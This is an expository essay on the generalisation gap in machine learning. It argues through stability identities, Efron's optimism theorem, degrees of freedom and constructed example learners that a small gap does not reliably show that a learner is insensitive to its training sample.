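# The generalisation gap as a measure of sensitivity to the training sample, and its limits for comparing models

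## Training error, held-out error and the case for preferring a small gap

The generalisation gap is a model's error on new data minus its error on the data it trained on. Most models do better on their training data, so the gap is usually positive. A large gap is the standard sign of overfitting, which means the model has fitted accidents of its training data as well as patterns that carry over to new cases. Computing the gap takes almost no extra work, since developers normally have both error figures already, and many people use it to compare models as well as to diagnose a single one.

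Models are harder to compare when they do equally well on new data but have different gaps. Suppose model A correctly classifies 99% of its training examples and 90% of examples it has never seen, while model B correctly classifies 92% and 90%. The gap is 9 percentage points for A and 2 for B. People often prefer B, reasoning that A depends more on the particular examples in its training data. Whether they are right depends on what the gap measures.

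### The quantities involved

A *sample* is the set of labelled examples available for training. *How Ensemble Learning Balances Accuracy and Overfitting* (Mohammad, 2025) works with several samples, including a widely used set of 768 medical records of women of Pima heritage. Each record has eight measurements, such as age and blood glucose, and the task is to predict the onset of diabetes.

A *loss* measures how wrong a single prediction is. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Squared loss is the square of the difference between prediction and outcome, so a forecast of 23 degrees for a day that reaches 20 has a loss of 9.

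The *algorithm* is the whole training procedure, and the *fitted model* is the one predictor it returns for a given sample. For example, logistic regression is an algorithm that learns a weight for each measurement and turns the weighted sum into a probability. The weights it learns from one sample of 600 women are a fitted model, and another 600 women would give different weights. Only the algorithm can be "sensitive to the sample", because the fitted model is a fixed function once training ends.

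*Training error*, also called empirical risk, is the average loss of the fitted model on the examples it trained on. *Risk* is its expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. Developers can't compute the risk directly because they don't have the whole distribution, so they estimate it with the *held-out error*, the average loss on examples set aside from training. For logistic regression on the diabetes data, Mohammad's figures give a training error of 20.2% and a held-out error of 22.6%.

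Held-out error is a reliable estimate only if the held-out examples are properly separated from the data used to build the model. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, insist that held-out examples be kept out of model selection as well as fitting, and that the split reflect what will be new when the model is used. Their example is 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which amount to 30 independent units if the model has to work on new people. If segments from one person are on both sides of the split, the held-out error can underestimate the error on new people, which makes the measured gap smaller even though the model is no better.

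Size matters as well. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expectation, guarantees with 95% confidence that the risk exceeds the held-out error by no more than about 1.2 percentage points when there are 10,000 held-out examples. With the 154 or so women in one fifth of the diabetes data, the same guarantee stretches to almost ten points. (It is a worst-case bound, and the typical miss is a good deal smaller.)

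The *generalisation gap* is risk minus training error. Rearranged, with $f$ for the fitted model, $R$ for risk and $\hat R_S$ for training error on the sample $S$:

$$R(f) = \hat R_S(f) + \text{gap}(f)$$

On the diabetes data, with held-out error as an estimate of risk, the identity "risk equals training error plus gap" becomes 22.6 = 20.2 + 2.4. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, calls the identity tautological yet important because once optimisation has made the training error small, only the gap remains a concern. Hardt and Recht mention "generalization error" and "excess risk" as other names for the gap. Another textbook, *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), takes its absolute value, which hides whether the model did better or worse on its training data. It also objects to defining the gap as test error minus training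 error, because test error only estimates risk, and treating the two as the same can obscure noise in the test set, reuse of the test data, and shifts in the distribution.

The gap arises because the algorithm chooses the model's weights using the same records on which training error is measured. If a doctor wrote down a rule before seeing any of the 768 records, such as "predict diabetes whenever glucose is above a certain level", its error on those records would differ from its risk only by chance, in either direction, and the difference would average out to zero over many samples. A fitted model's training error tends to be lower than its risk, because the algorithm picks weights that do well on these women, partly by matching patterns peculiar to them.

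The *realised gap* is the gap for one model fitted to one sample. The *expected gap* is the average realised gap over random draws of the training sample, so it is a property of the algorithm at a given sample size. If three clinics each recruit 600 women, run the same logistic regression and find realised gaps of 1, 2 and 6 points, the mean of 3 is a crude estimate of the expected gap. Mohammad's 2.4 points is something between a realised gap and an expected gap, because it is an average over many splits of data from the same 768 women. As Baygin and colleagues point out, repeatedly splitting one data set cannot show how results would vary across fresh ones.

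### Bias and variance

Statisticians also divide up the risk without using training error. Running the same algorithm on many freshly drawn training samples gives a range of predictions at any one fixed input. *Bias* is the distance between the average of those predictions and the true mean outcome at that input. *Variance* is how widely the predictions scatter around their own average. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship is biased, since every sample gives roughly the same wrong line. A high-degree polynomial fitted to a dozen noisy points has high variance, because the curve changes a lot from one sample to the next.

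Under squared loss these quantities add up exactly. At an input $x_0$ with outcome $Y_0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y_0 - \hat f(x_0))^2\big] = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

where the noise is the spread in outcomes that would remain even if the true mean were known. Say the true mean is 10, the noise variance is 2, and the algorithm predicts 9 on half of all samples and 13 on the other half. The average prediction is 11, so the squared bias is 1. Each prediction lies 2 away from that average, so the variance is 4, and the expected squared error is 2 + 1 + 4 = 7.

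The sum is specific to squared loss. Baygin and colleagues caution that classification has analogous ideas but no single universal identity of this kind. So anyone who calls a classifier "high-variance" because of a 9-point gap is borrowing a term from squared-error regression and assuming that the difference between training and held-out error shows how much predictions vary across training samples. The formula doesn't support that assumption, because it doesn't include training error.

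### How practitioners use the gap

Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, builds the gap into the rule for choosing a model. The study fine-tunes three language models of the BERT family on four labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Training runs for up to four epochs (passes over the data), and Valdes Gonzalez saves a copy of the model, a checkpoint, after each. The winner is the checkpoint with the highest value of

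$$\text{Score} = F1_{\text{val}} - |F1_{\text{val}} - F1_{\text{train}}|$$

F1 is an accuracy-like measure that balances false alarms against missed cases. "Val" marks the validation split, which is used to choose between checkpoints but not for fitting.

This penalty can outweigh a gain in validation F1. When training F1 is above validation F1, as it usually is, the score equals twice the validation F1 minus the training F1. A further epoch then improves the score only if it raises validation F1 by more than half as much as it raises training F1. If training F1 is lower, the score equals training F1 and validation F1 has no effect. With accuracy in place of F1, model A would score 81 and model B 88, and A would need 93.5% held-out accuracy to match B. The rule can therefore favour a model with lower held-out accuracy because its gap is smaller.

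Something like that seems to have happened on a small scale. The first epoch was selected in every experiment, even though Valdes Gonzalez describes the validation figures of later epochs as "comparable or marginally higher". (According to one passage of the methods, the highest validation F1 decides instead, which is hard to reconcile with this.) Valdes Gonzalez argues that selection on validation F1 alone can reward lucky fluctuations in training, and that an inflated training score signals "brittle decision behavior" in a classifier that has to stay consistent under noise and moderate shifts in the data. These concerns are sensible, but the study reports results only for first-epoch checkpoints, so readers cannot check whether the rejected ones were more brittle. Valdes Gonzalez uses the score only to choose checkpoints for a given model and data set, and compares different kinds of model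 on their test results.

Mohammad makes a milder use of the gap, reporting it next to accuracy as a diagnostic. The study compares single models with ensembles, which combine many models into one, on four tabular data sets. It computes training accuracy minus test accuracy and treats larger positive values as more overfitting. Mohammad bases this reading on bias and variance, calling the gap a "model-agnostic proxy for bias-variance behaviour". A decision tree grown without limits can nearly memorise its sample, and its training accuracy is often far above its test accuracy. Small changes in the sample can also produce a very different tree. A random forest averages many such trees, each grown on a random resample of the data, so their quirks tend to cancel out. On heart-disease records, Mohammad reports a gap of roughly 8 points for a single tree and 1.9 for the forest, which is consistent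 with the gap tracking variance.

The diabetes data supply a real pair not unlike A and B:

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting (an ensemble of trees built in sequence) | 82.2% | 78.1% | 4.1 points |
| Logistic regression | 79.8% | 77.4% | 2.4 points |

Mohammad found no statistically significant difference in accuracy among the top models here. For such noisy data, Mohammad recommends starting with logistic regression and keeping an ensemble only if its gain in cross-validation is statistically significant and exceeds 2 points. This recommendation favours the model with the smaller gap, although it doesn't mention the gap, and Mohammad warns in the accompanying discussion that extra capacity may fit noise. On credit-card data, however, where over 99% of transactions are legitimate, every model had a gap under 0.2 points, and Mohammad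 concludes that the gap is insufficient by itself.

### The argument in three premises

Neither study spells out a full argument for preferring small gaps. Put together from the reasons they give, it would go like this:

1. A small gap shows that the learner is insensitive to its sample.
2. Insensitive learners predict better.
3. So, of two equally accurate models, the one with the smaller gap is preferable.

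People state premise 1 with great confidence. *Automated Quality Assessment of Geospatial Vector Data* (2026), a study of models that detect drawing errors in digital street maps, holds that models with closely matched training and test performance "prove that they are not simply relying on memorization". Learning theory most readily offers the converse. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* explains that a model insensitive to changes in single training examples will have a small gap. Inferring insensitivity from a small gap is a separate step. Hardt and Recht prove that the expected gap equals average stability, one particular average of such sensitivity, so the premise has a sound basis. But "insensitive to its sample" can mean several other things, and a developer usually has one realised gap rather than the expected gap.

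Premise 2 is appealing because expected squared error is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance, so lowering the variance must lower the error if noise and bias stay fixed. In practice, bias rarely stays fixed. *Mathematics of Data Science* describes a fundamental tension in which reducing variance often increases bias. Its standard example is ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients of a linear model towards zero and accepts some bias for a potentially large cut in variance. This can lower the total error, but with enough shrinkage the predictions hardly respond to the training data at all.

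Premise 3 would decide between models A and B, but it needs support that the other two premises do not obviously provide. If insensitivity to the training sample reduces errors on new data, each model's 90% held-out accuracy already includes that benefit. A case for B has to identify a benefit that held-out accuracy misses, perhaps steadier behaviour when the data shift, which the penalty in Valdes Gonzalez's score is meant to encourage. Both models have a held-out error of 10%, made up of 1% training error and a 9-point gap for A, and 8% training error and a 2-point gap for B. This arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer either model.

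## Why the expected gap equals the effect of replacing one training example

According to premise 1, a small gap shows that a learner is insensitive to its sample. This link needs a proof, because the gap compares two errors of one fitted model, whereas sensitivity is about how models fitted to different samples differ. A short proof shows that the two are exactly equal, provided that the gap is the expected gap and sensitivity is the change in loss on an example when that example enters or leaves the training sample.

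### Swapping one example

The sample is $S = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$, where each example $z_i$ is an input with its label. The algorithm $A$ returns the model $A(S)$, whose loss on an example $z$ is $\ell(A(S), z)$. The proof in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* uses a second set of examples, $z'_1, \dots, z'_n$, from the same distribution. Hardt and Recht call it a ghost sample because it exists only for the argument. Replacing $z_i$ with $z'_i$ in the original sample gives $S^{(i)}$.

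In the diabetes example, $S$ could be the records of 600 women, $z_{17}$ the record of the seventeenth, and $z'_{17}$ the record of a woman from the same population who never took part. Then $S^{(17)}$ contains $z'_{17}$ and the records of the other 599 women.

Start with the risk. The newcomer is not in $S$, so the model's expected loss on her record is its expected risk. This is true at every position $i$, which gives

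$$\mathbb{E}[R(A(S))] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S), z'_i)\big].$$

Training error is the average of $\ell(A(S), z_i)$ over the sample. Now exchange the names of $z_i$ and $z'_i$. Both are independent draws from one distribution, so exchanging them leaves every probability as it was. The sample that contains the renamed example is now $S^{(i)}$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S), z_i)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S^{(i)}), z'_i)\big].$$

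Averaging this over $i$ and subtracting it from the expression for the risk gives the identity:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S), z'_i) - \ell(A(S^{(i)}), z'_i)\big].$$

Both terms in the bracket are losses on the same example, $z'_i$, which the first model has not trained on and the second has. The right-hand side is the algorithm's *average stability*, the average amount by which the loss on an example falls when that example replaces another in the training sample. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) also gives the reverse case, in which the original example is replaced and its loss rises from $\ell(A(S), z_i)$ to $\ell(A(S^{(i)}), z_i)$. The average rise equals the average fall in the first case.

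The identity holds for any loss, any algorithm and any sample size, provided the expectations exist. Zhao (2026) stresses in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the proof only requires being able to exchange two examples, and doesn't need a concentration inequality such as Hoeffding's. The algorithm can also treat positions in the sample differently, for example by giving the first example special weight, because the effect of replacement is averaged over all $n$ positions. Sridharan (2012), in *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint*, calls this average replace-one stability and warns that replacing an example and deleting one lead to notions of stability that are not comparable in general. Replacement suits this proof because both models are then trained on $n$ examples.

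The proof requires independent draws from one distribution. The 600 brain-recording segments that Baygin and colleagues use as a cautionary example violate this condition. When one segment is replaced, about 19 others from the same person remain in the sample, so replacing single segments can understate the gap on new people. The identity holds if all of one person's segments are replaced together. Even then, it fails if the new cases come from a different population, such as patients at another hospital, because the new person and the person replaced are not exchangeable.

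### The mean of ten scores

A simple learner predicts the average of the numbers it is given. Suppose ten people sit a test, and scores in the population have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The learner predicts that the next person will score $\bar y$, the average of the ten scores, and the loss is squared error.

A new score varies around $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ scores varies around $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2/n$, independently of the new score, so the expected test error is

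$$\mathbb{E}[(y' - \bar y)^2] = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

A training score isn't independent of $\bar y$, since it makes up one $n$th of it. The covariance between them (the average product of their deviations from their means) is $\sigma^2/n$, and it brings the expected squared difference down by twice that amount:

$$\mathbb{E}[(y_i - \bar y)^2] = \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} - \frac{2\sigma^2}{n} = \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

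The expected gap is therefore $2\sigma^2/n$. For ten scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, $\sigma^2 = 100$, so the expected test error is 110, the expected training error is 90 and the expected gap is 20.

Swapping scores gives the same 20. If the ten scores average 60 and a fresh score of 80 replaces a 58, the average rises to 62.2 and the squared error on the 80 falls from 400 to about 317, a drop of about 83. If a fresh 61 replaces a 71 instead, the average falls to 59 and the squared error on the 61 rises from 1 to 4, which counts as a drop of −3. Over all possible samples and fresh scores, the drop averages exactly 20.

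As the second swap shows, the changes can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. Some contrived algorithms even have a negative expected gap. One that predicts $-\bar y$ moves away from each score it trains on, and the same calculation gives it an expected gap of $-2\sigma^2/n$. *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the expected gap is never negative under empirical risk minimisation, where the algorithm picks the model with the lowest training error from a fixed class. If the same algorithm fits a second model to a separate sample of the same size, that model's error on the first sample can't be lower than the first model's, which is the minimum for the class. The second model wasn't trained on the first sample, so its expected error there equals the expected risk. Expected training error is therefore at most expected risk.

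The identity also holds only on average over samples, and the gap in a single sample can be far from that average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the realised gap for ten of them has a standard deviation of about 45, more than twice its mean of 20. The gap is negative in more than a quarter of samples, usually because the ten scores are unusually spread out, which pushes the training error above the risk. A developer who saw only one such sample would conclude that the average of the ten scores predicts new scores better than it predicts those ten.

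### Optimism

In the calculation for the mean, the whole gap came from the covariance between each score and the prediction. Statisticians had found decades earlier that this is true of every algorithm under squared error, in a slightly different setting where the inputs are fixed and only the labels vary. For the diabetes data, this means keeping the same 600 women and their measurements, and redrawing whether each woman develops the disease.

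The statistician Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, named the shortfall of the training error *optimism*. It is the error on new labels at the training inputs minus the training error, and its average over the training labels is the expected optimism. Take one input, and let $y$ be its training label, $y^*$ a new label at the same input, and $m$ the fitted value, meaning the model's prediction there. Then

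$$(y^* - m)^2 - (y - m)^2 = (y^{*})^2 - y^2 - 2m(y^* - y).$$

On average the first two terms on the right cancel, because $y^*$ and $y$ have the same distribution. The new label is independent of $m$, so the average of $m y^*$ is just the product of the two means. The average of $m y$ exceeds that product by the covariance between $y$ and $m$. What remains is $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y, m)$, and averaging over the $n$ training inputs gives Efron's theorem:

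$$\text{expected optimism} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Cov}(y_i, \hat f(x_i)).$$

The covariance is positive when a label that happens to be high raises its own fitted value. This effect of a training example on the model's prediction for that same example is called *self-influence*. In *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) point out that the theorem makes no assumptions about how the algorithm produces its fitted values, so the model could be a straight line or a neural network.

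The renaming argument behind the swapping identity still works if $y_i^*$ replaces $y_i$ while the input stays fixed, so the expected optimism equals the average change in loss on a label when that label enters the sample. Under squared error, the covariance in the theorem is another way of writing this change.

The theorem also covers classifiers, because squared error is the same as zero-one loss when labels and predictions are both 0 or 1. Efron gives the example of a logistic regression fitted to 100 field goal attempts by a professional American football player, which predicts from the distance whether each kick succeeded. It mispredicted 31 of the 100 kicks. Efron estimated the expected optimism at 1.2 percentage points, so the corrected error rate is about 32%. When Efron refitted the model to 20 of the kicks, chosen at random, it mispredicted 8 of them and the estimated optimism rose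 to 6.6 points. Both models have two parameters, but each kick influences the second model far more.

Efron was explicit that these are estimates of an average. An analyst would prefer to know the optimism of the model in hand, but "must settle for estimating" the expected optimism. In a simulation with 100 training samples of 20 observations each, Efron found an average training error of 25.4% and an average true error of 34.2%, a gap of 8.8 points. The true error exceeded the training error in only 80% of the samples.

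### Degrees of freedom

Dividing the sum of covariances by the noise variance $\sigma^2$ of the labels turns it into a count, the *degrees of freedom* of the algorithm:

$$\mathrm{df} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Cov}(y_i, \hat f(x_i)), \qquad \text{expected optimism} = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathrm{df}.$$

According to Luan, Lee and Zhu (2021), in *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression*, Efron gave this formal definition in 2004. People often read the degrees of freedom as the number of free parameters. For the mean of ten scores, each of the ten covariances is $\sigma^2/10$, so the degrees of freedom come to 1, which is the number of quantities the algorithm estimates.

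A covariance describes what would happen over many redraws of the labels, and an analyst has only one set. A formula due to the statistician Charles Stein gets around this. If the noise is Gaussian and the fitted values vary smoothly enough with the labels, then

$$\mathrm{df} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial \hat f(x_i)}{\partial y_i}\right].$$

Each derivative is the rate at which a fitted value changes with its own label. In principle, one could estimate it by changing a label slightly, refitting, and measuring how much the prediction at that input changes. The formula follows from a property of the Gaussian density $\varphi$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, which satisfies $(y-\mu)\varphi(y) = -\sigma^2\varphi'(y)$. Substituting this into the covariance integral and integrating by parts moves the derivative from the density onto the fitted value.

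The sum of the derivatives at the observed labels is then an unbiased estimate of the degrees of freedom. Multiplying it by $2\sigma^2/n$ and adding the training error gives an unbiased estimate of the error on new labels at the same inputs, without any held-out data. This requires a value for $\sigma^2$, which is often hard to obtain. The smoothness condition also matters, because the derivatives miss jumps in the predictions that Efron's covariance formula includes. In a decision tree, for example, a small change to one label usually changes only the average in its own leaf, but occasionally it changes where the tree splits and makes the predictions jump.

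For many standard algorithms, the fitted values are weighted sums of the training labels, $\hat y = Hy$, where the matrix $H$ depends only on the inputs. The derivative of a fitted value $\hat y_i$ with respect to its own label $y_i$ is then the diagonal entry $h_{ii}$. The degrees of freedom are the sum of these diagonal entries, the trace of $H$, whether or not the noise is Gaussian.

For least squares with $p$ linearly independent features in a matrix $X$, the weights are $H = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$. The trace of a product doesn't change when its first factor moves to the end, so $H$ has the same trace as $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top X$, which is the $p \times p$ identity matrix and has trace $p$. The expected optimism is therefore $2\sigma^2 p/n$. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) fits a polynomial with five coefficients by least squares to 20 simulated points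 with noise variance 2, for which the formula gives an expected gap of 1. In the one sample shown, the training error was 1.99 and the error on new labels at the same inputs was 2.40, a realised gap of 0.41.

Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared errors plus $\lambda$ times the sum of squared coefficients, so $H$ becomes $X(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top$. Its trace is $\sum_j \omega_j/(\omega_j + \lambda)$, where the $\omega_j$ are the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$ and measure how much the inputs vary in each direction. At $\lambda = 0$ every term is 1 and the trace is $p$. As $\lambda$ grows, the terms shrink towards 0, fastest in the directions where the inputs vary least.

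In $k$-nearest neighbours, the prediction at any input is the average label of the $k$ closest training examples. A training example is its own closest neighbour, so its label has weight $1/k$ in its own fitted value. Summing these weights over all $n$ training examples gives $n/k$ degrees of freedom.

The following figures are for 100 training examples. The ridge regression has ten uncorrelated features with mean zero and unit variance, and $\lambda = 100$, which halves every coefficient.

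| Algorithm | Average weight of a label in its own fitted value | Degrees of freedom | Expected gap, fixed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02σ² |
| Ridge regression, 10 features | 0.05 | 5 | 0.10σ² |
| Least squares, 10 features | 0.10 | 10 | 0.20σ² |
| k-nearest neighbours, k = 5 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.40σ² |

The last column is always twice the second, times $\sigma^2$. For these algorithms, a ranking by expected gap is a ranking by how much each label counts towards its own prediction. (At the far end, an interpolating model has $n$ degrees of freedom, whatever it predicts between the training inputs.)

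### New labels at old inputs, or new inputs as well

A deployed model is rarely applied to its training inputs again; a new patient, for example, has different measurements. In machine learning, the risk is therefore an average over new inputs as well as new labels. The swapping identity covers new inputs because it replaces the whole example, whereas Efron's theorem covers only new labels at the training inputs.

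Least squares shows how much this can matter. Suppose the true mean is linear in $d$ features, the features are Gaussian, and the noise has constant variance $\sigma^2$. The expected training error is $\sigma^2(1 - d/n)$ in both settings. At the training inputs, the expected error on new labels is $\sigma^2(1 + d/n)$. At fresh inputs it is $\sigma^2(1 + d/(n-d-1))$, so the expected gap becomes

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{d}{n} + \frac{d}{n-d-1}\right).$$

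With 100 training examples, the two versions of the gap compare as follows:

| Features | Expected gap, fixed inputs | Expected gap, fresh inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10σ² | 0.10σ² |
| 50 | 1.00σ² | 1.52σ² |
| 90 | 1.80σ² | 10.90σ² |

With few features there is hardly any difference. With 90 features and 100 examples, some combinations of the features barely vary within the sample, so the data give imprecise estimates of the coefficients along those directions. This causes little error at the training inputs, because they barely vary in those directions. Fresh inputs vary by the usual amount in every direction, so the badly estimated coefficients produce large errors.

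The formula does not depend on the true coefficients or on the correlations between features. Patil and colleagues also show that the features need not be Gaussian. When $n$ and $d$ grow together with $d/n$ fixed below 1, the gap approaches the same limit for a broad class of feature distributions. With half as many features as examples, that limit is $1.5\sigma^2$. The true mean must be linear, however, because otherwise bias also contributes to the gap.

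For squared error in general, Patil and colleagues use a decomposition by Rosset and Tibshirani. The expected gap at fresh inputs is the sum of three parts: the expected optimism at fixed inputs, the squared bias at fresh inputs minus that at the training inputs, and the same difference for variance. With 50 features and 100 examples, these parts are $1.00\sigma^2$, zero and $0.52\sigma^2$. About a third of the gap therefore comes from which inputs were in the sample, and Efron's covariances do not include this part.

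The bias term can be the whole gap. Suppose surveyors measure the height of the ground at 100 places without error, and a map gives every other place the height of the nearest measured point. Its training error is zero, but it has errors elsewhere. Measuring the same places again would give the same heights, so the expected optimism at fixed inputs is zero. The swapping identity still holds. When a new place is swapped into the survey, the map becomes exact there, and the average improvement is the expected gap. A positive gap here means that the map contains true information about the sampled places that does not fully generalise to others. A gap therefore does not always measure how much noise a model has fitted, although it is commonly read that way.

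Premise 1 is therefore right in one exact sense. The expected gap is average self-influence, where self-influence is the change in loss on an example when the whole example, input and label, is added to the training sample. Suppose the gaps of models A and B, 9 points and 2 points, were expected gaps. Then training on an example would cut the chance of misclassifying it from 10% to 1% for A's algorithm, and from 10% to 8% for B's. A's algorithm would be more sensitive to its sample in this respect. But the expected gap covers only the swapped example, so it doesn't measure how far A's predictions for everyone else would move with a different sample. It is also an average, whereas uniform stability is the largest change in loss on any example that a single replacement can cause.

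## Kinds of sensitivity, and those the gap does not register

A clinic will use the diabetes model on women whose records were not in the training sample. The expected gap doesn't measure how much the predictions for these women change when the sample changes, but other measures in learning theory do.

### Four measures

Some of these measures come from work on *leave-one-out* testing, in which a developer retrains a model $n$ times, each time omitting one example and testing on it. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules*, showed that the resulting error estimate is accurate if dropping one training example rarely changes the prediction for a new example. Kearns and Ron (1997), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, credited them with the idea and named it hypothesis stability. Bousquet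 and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, restated it in terms of loss, alongside two related measures.

As before, $S^{(i)}$ is the sample in which a fresh example replaces $z_i$. *Hypothesis stability* is the average size of the change in loss on an example $z$ that belongs to neither sample:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\ell(A(S), z) - \ell(A(S^{(i)}), z)\big|.$$

*Pointwise hypothesis stability* is the same average for the example that leaves the sample:

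$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\ell(A(S), z_i) - \ell(A(S^{(i)}), z_i)\big|.$$

*Uniform stability* is the largest possible change in the loss on any example, over all samples and all replacements. Despite the name "stability", a small value of any of the three measures means a stable algorithm, and 0 means that the loss never changes. Bousquet and Elisseeff define all three by removing an example rather than replacing it. They show that if no removal changes any loss by more than $\beta$, no replacement changes any loss by more than $2\beta$.

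*Prediction variance* is the variance term from the formula for squared error, taken at one new input, so it reflects a redraw of the whole sample. For a classifier, the natural counterpart is the chance that two models trained on independent samples give that input different labels. (If the labels are 0 and 1, this chance is exactly twice the variance.)

### Which measures limit which

An average can't exceed the maximum, so a small uniform stability guarantees small values of both hypothesis stabilities. This guarantee is of little use for error rates because, as Bousquet and Elisseeff point out, uniform stability under zero-one loss is either 0, in which case the algorithm returns the same classifier for every sample, or 1. In $k$-nearest neighbours with a majority vote, for example, replacing one neighbour can change the result of a close vote, so the uniform stability is 1. The hypothesis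 stability is still small, because a given training example is among the $k$ nearest to a new case with probability only $k/n$, which is 0.5% with five neighbours and 1,000 examples.

A small pointwise stability also guarantees a small hypothesis stability. If two samples differ only in the seventeenth record, and a new woman is in neither, putting her record in seventeenth place gives a third sample that differs from each of them only in that record. If including her barely changes the loss on her record in either case, the losses on it under the two original samples must be close together. Hypothesis stability is therefore at most twice pointwise stability. Kutin and Niyogi (2002), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, use the same step to show that stability at the altered example implies stability of the risk.

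*Error stability*, or stability of the risk, is a weaker measure that Kearns and Ron introduced because they thought hypothesis stability was too demanding for many algorithms. Two very different classifiers can have almost the same risk, and an algorithm may return one of them when trained on a small sample and the other after a few more examples are added. Many individual predictions then change while the risk stays almost the same.

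The expected gap is pointwise hypothesis stability without the absolute value bars. Its size therefore can't exceed the pointwise stability, but it can be much smaller if rises and falls in loss cancel. They can't cancel for algorithms that minimise the number of training errors over a fixed class. Kearns and Ron prove that if such an algorithm misclassifies an example it was trained on, it would also misclassify that example if trained without it. Removing an example therefore never lowers the loss on that example. For these algorithms, a small gap implies small changes in loss at the removed example, apart from any difference in risk between training on $n$ and on $n-1$ examples.

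*On Learnability, Complexity and Stability* (Villa, Rosasco and Poggio, 2013) reviews a theorem that, for binary classification, a class is learnable exactly when minimising training error over it is stable at the removed example. A class is learnable if some algorithm approaches the best classifier in the class under every distribution as the sample grows.

### A learner with no gap and unstable predictions

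Outside that family, cancellation can be complete. Suppose a hospital flips a fair coin for each patient in its training sample and records the result as 0 or 1. It also has two fixed classifiers, $g$ and $h$, which ignore the coins. Each misclassifies 10% of patients, never the same ones, so the two disagree on 20%. The algorithm adds up the coin results and returns $g$ if the sum is even and $h$ if it is odd.

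With two or more patients in the sample, the sum is equally likely to be even or odd whatever any one record contains, because the other coins are still random. The choice of classifier is therefore independent of each single patient. The expected loss is 10% on both a training patient and a new one, so the expected gap is exactly zero. The realised gap does not reveal the sensitivity either. It differs from zero only because a fixed classifier makes slightly more errors on some samples than on others, which is also true of the doctor's rule written before seeing any records.

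Yet replacing one patient in the sample switches the classifier half the time. A switch changes the prediction for 20% of patients, so one replacement has a 10% chance of changing the prediction for a new patient. Replacing the whole sample has the same chance of changing it. The loss on the patient who was replaced also changes 10% of the time, but it falls as often as it rises.

Kearns and Ron built a close forerunner of this learner. Its inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to $N-1$, with $N$ even, and the correct label is always 0. Every classifier in the class wrongly labels half of the inputs 1. Which half depends on the remainder when the sum of the training inputs is divided by $N$. Every classifier has a risk of 50%, so the error stability is perfect. With two or more examples, the expected gap is zero for the same reason as with the coins. Leave-one-out testing fails here because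 the $n$ tests on a given sample all come out the same way, so the estimate is always 0% or 100%.

The coins also show why replacing an example differs from removing it. Suppose the algorithm ignores a training patient's own coin when predicting for that patient. Removing the patient then never changes that prediction, so pointwise stability under removal is zero, but the removal still switches the classifier for new patients half the time. The argument with the seventeenth record works only for replacement.

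### A learner with a large gap and fixed predictions

Now suppose that a fixed rule always gives the correct diagnosis, but 10% of the recorded diagnoses are wrong, at random, so the rule has an error of 10% when measured against the records. The algorithm returns a model that combines this rule with a table of every training input and its recorded label. The model uses the stored label when an input exactly matches one in the table, and the rule otherwise. If the inputs are continuous measurements, a new patient's input matches a stored one with probability zero.

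This model has a training error of 0%, a test error of 10% and a gap of 10 points. Its predictions for new patients all come from the fixed rule, so they are the same for every training sample. Removing the table raises the training error to 10% on average and eliminates the gap, but does not change the test error or the predictions for new patients.

| | Coin-sum learner | Rule with table | Rule alone |
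|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Expected gap | 0 | 10 points | 0 |
| Pointwise hypothesis stability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hypothesis stability | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform stability | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chance that two samples give a new patient different labels | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Model A could work this way. With a fixed rule that has a 10% error and a table of nine tenths of its training labels, it would have a training error of about 1% and a gap of about 9 points, yet changing the sample would not alter its predictions for new cases. The coin-sum learner is sensitive to its sample but has no gap, so Premise 1 fails in both directions if "insensitive to its sample" refers to predictions on new cases.

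Kutin and Niyogi describe a similar learner, which returns stored labels at or very near its training inputs and one fixed label everywhere else. Changing one example barely affects its risk. But as the sample grows, its gap approaches the error rate of the fixed label, so error stability cannot guarantee a small gap.

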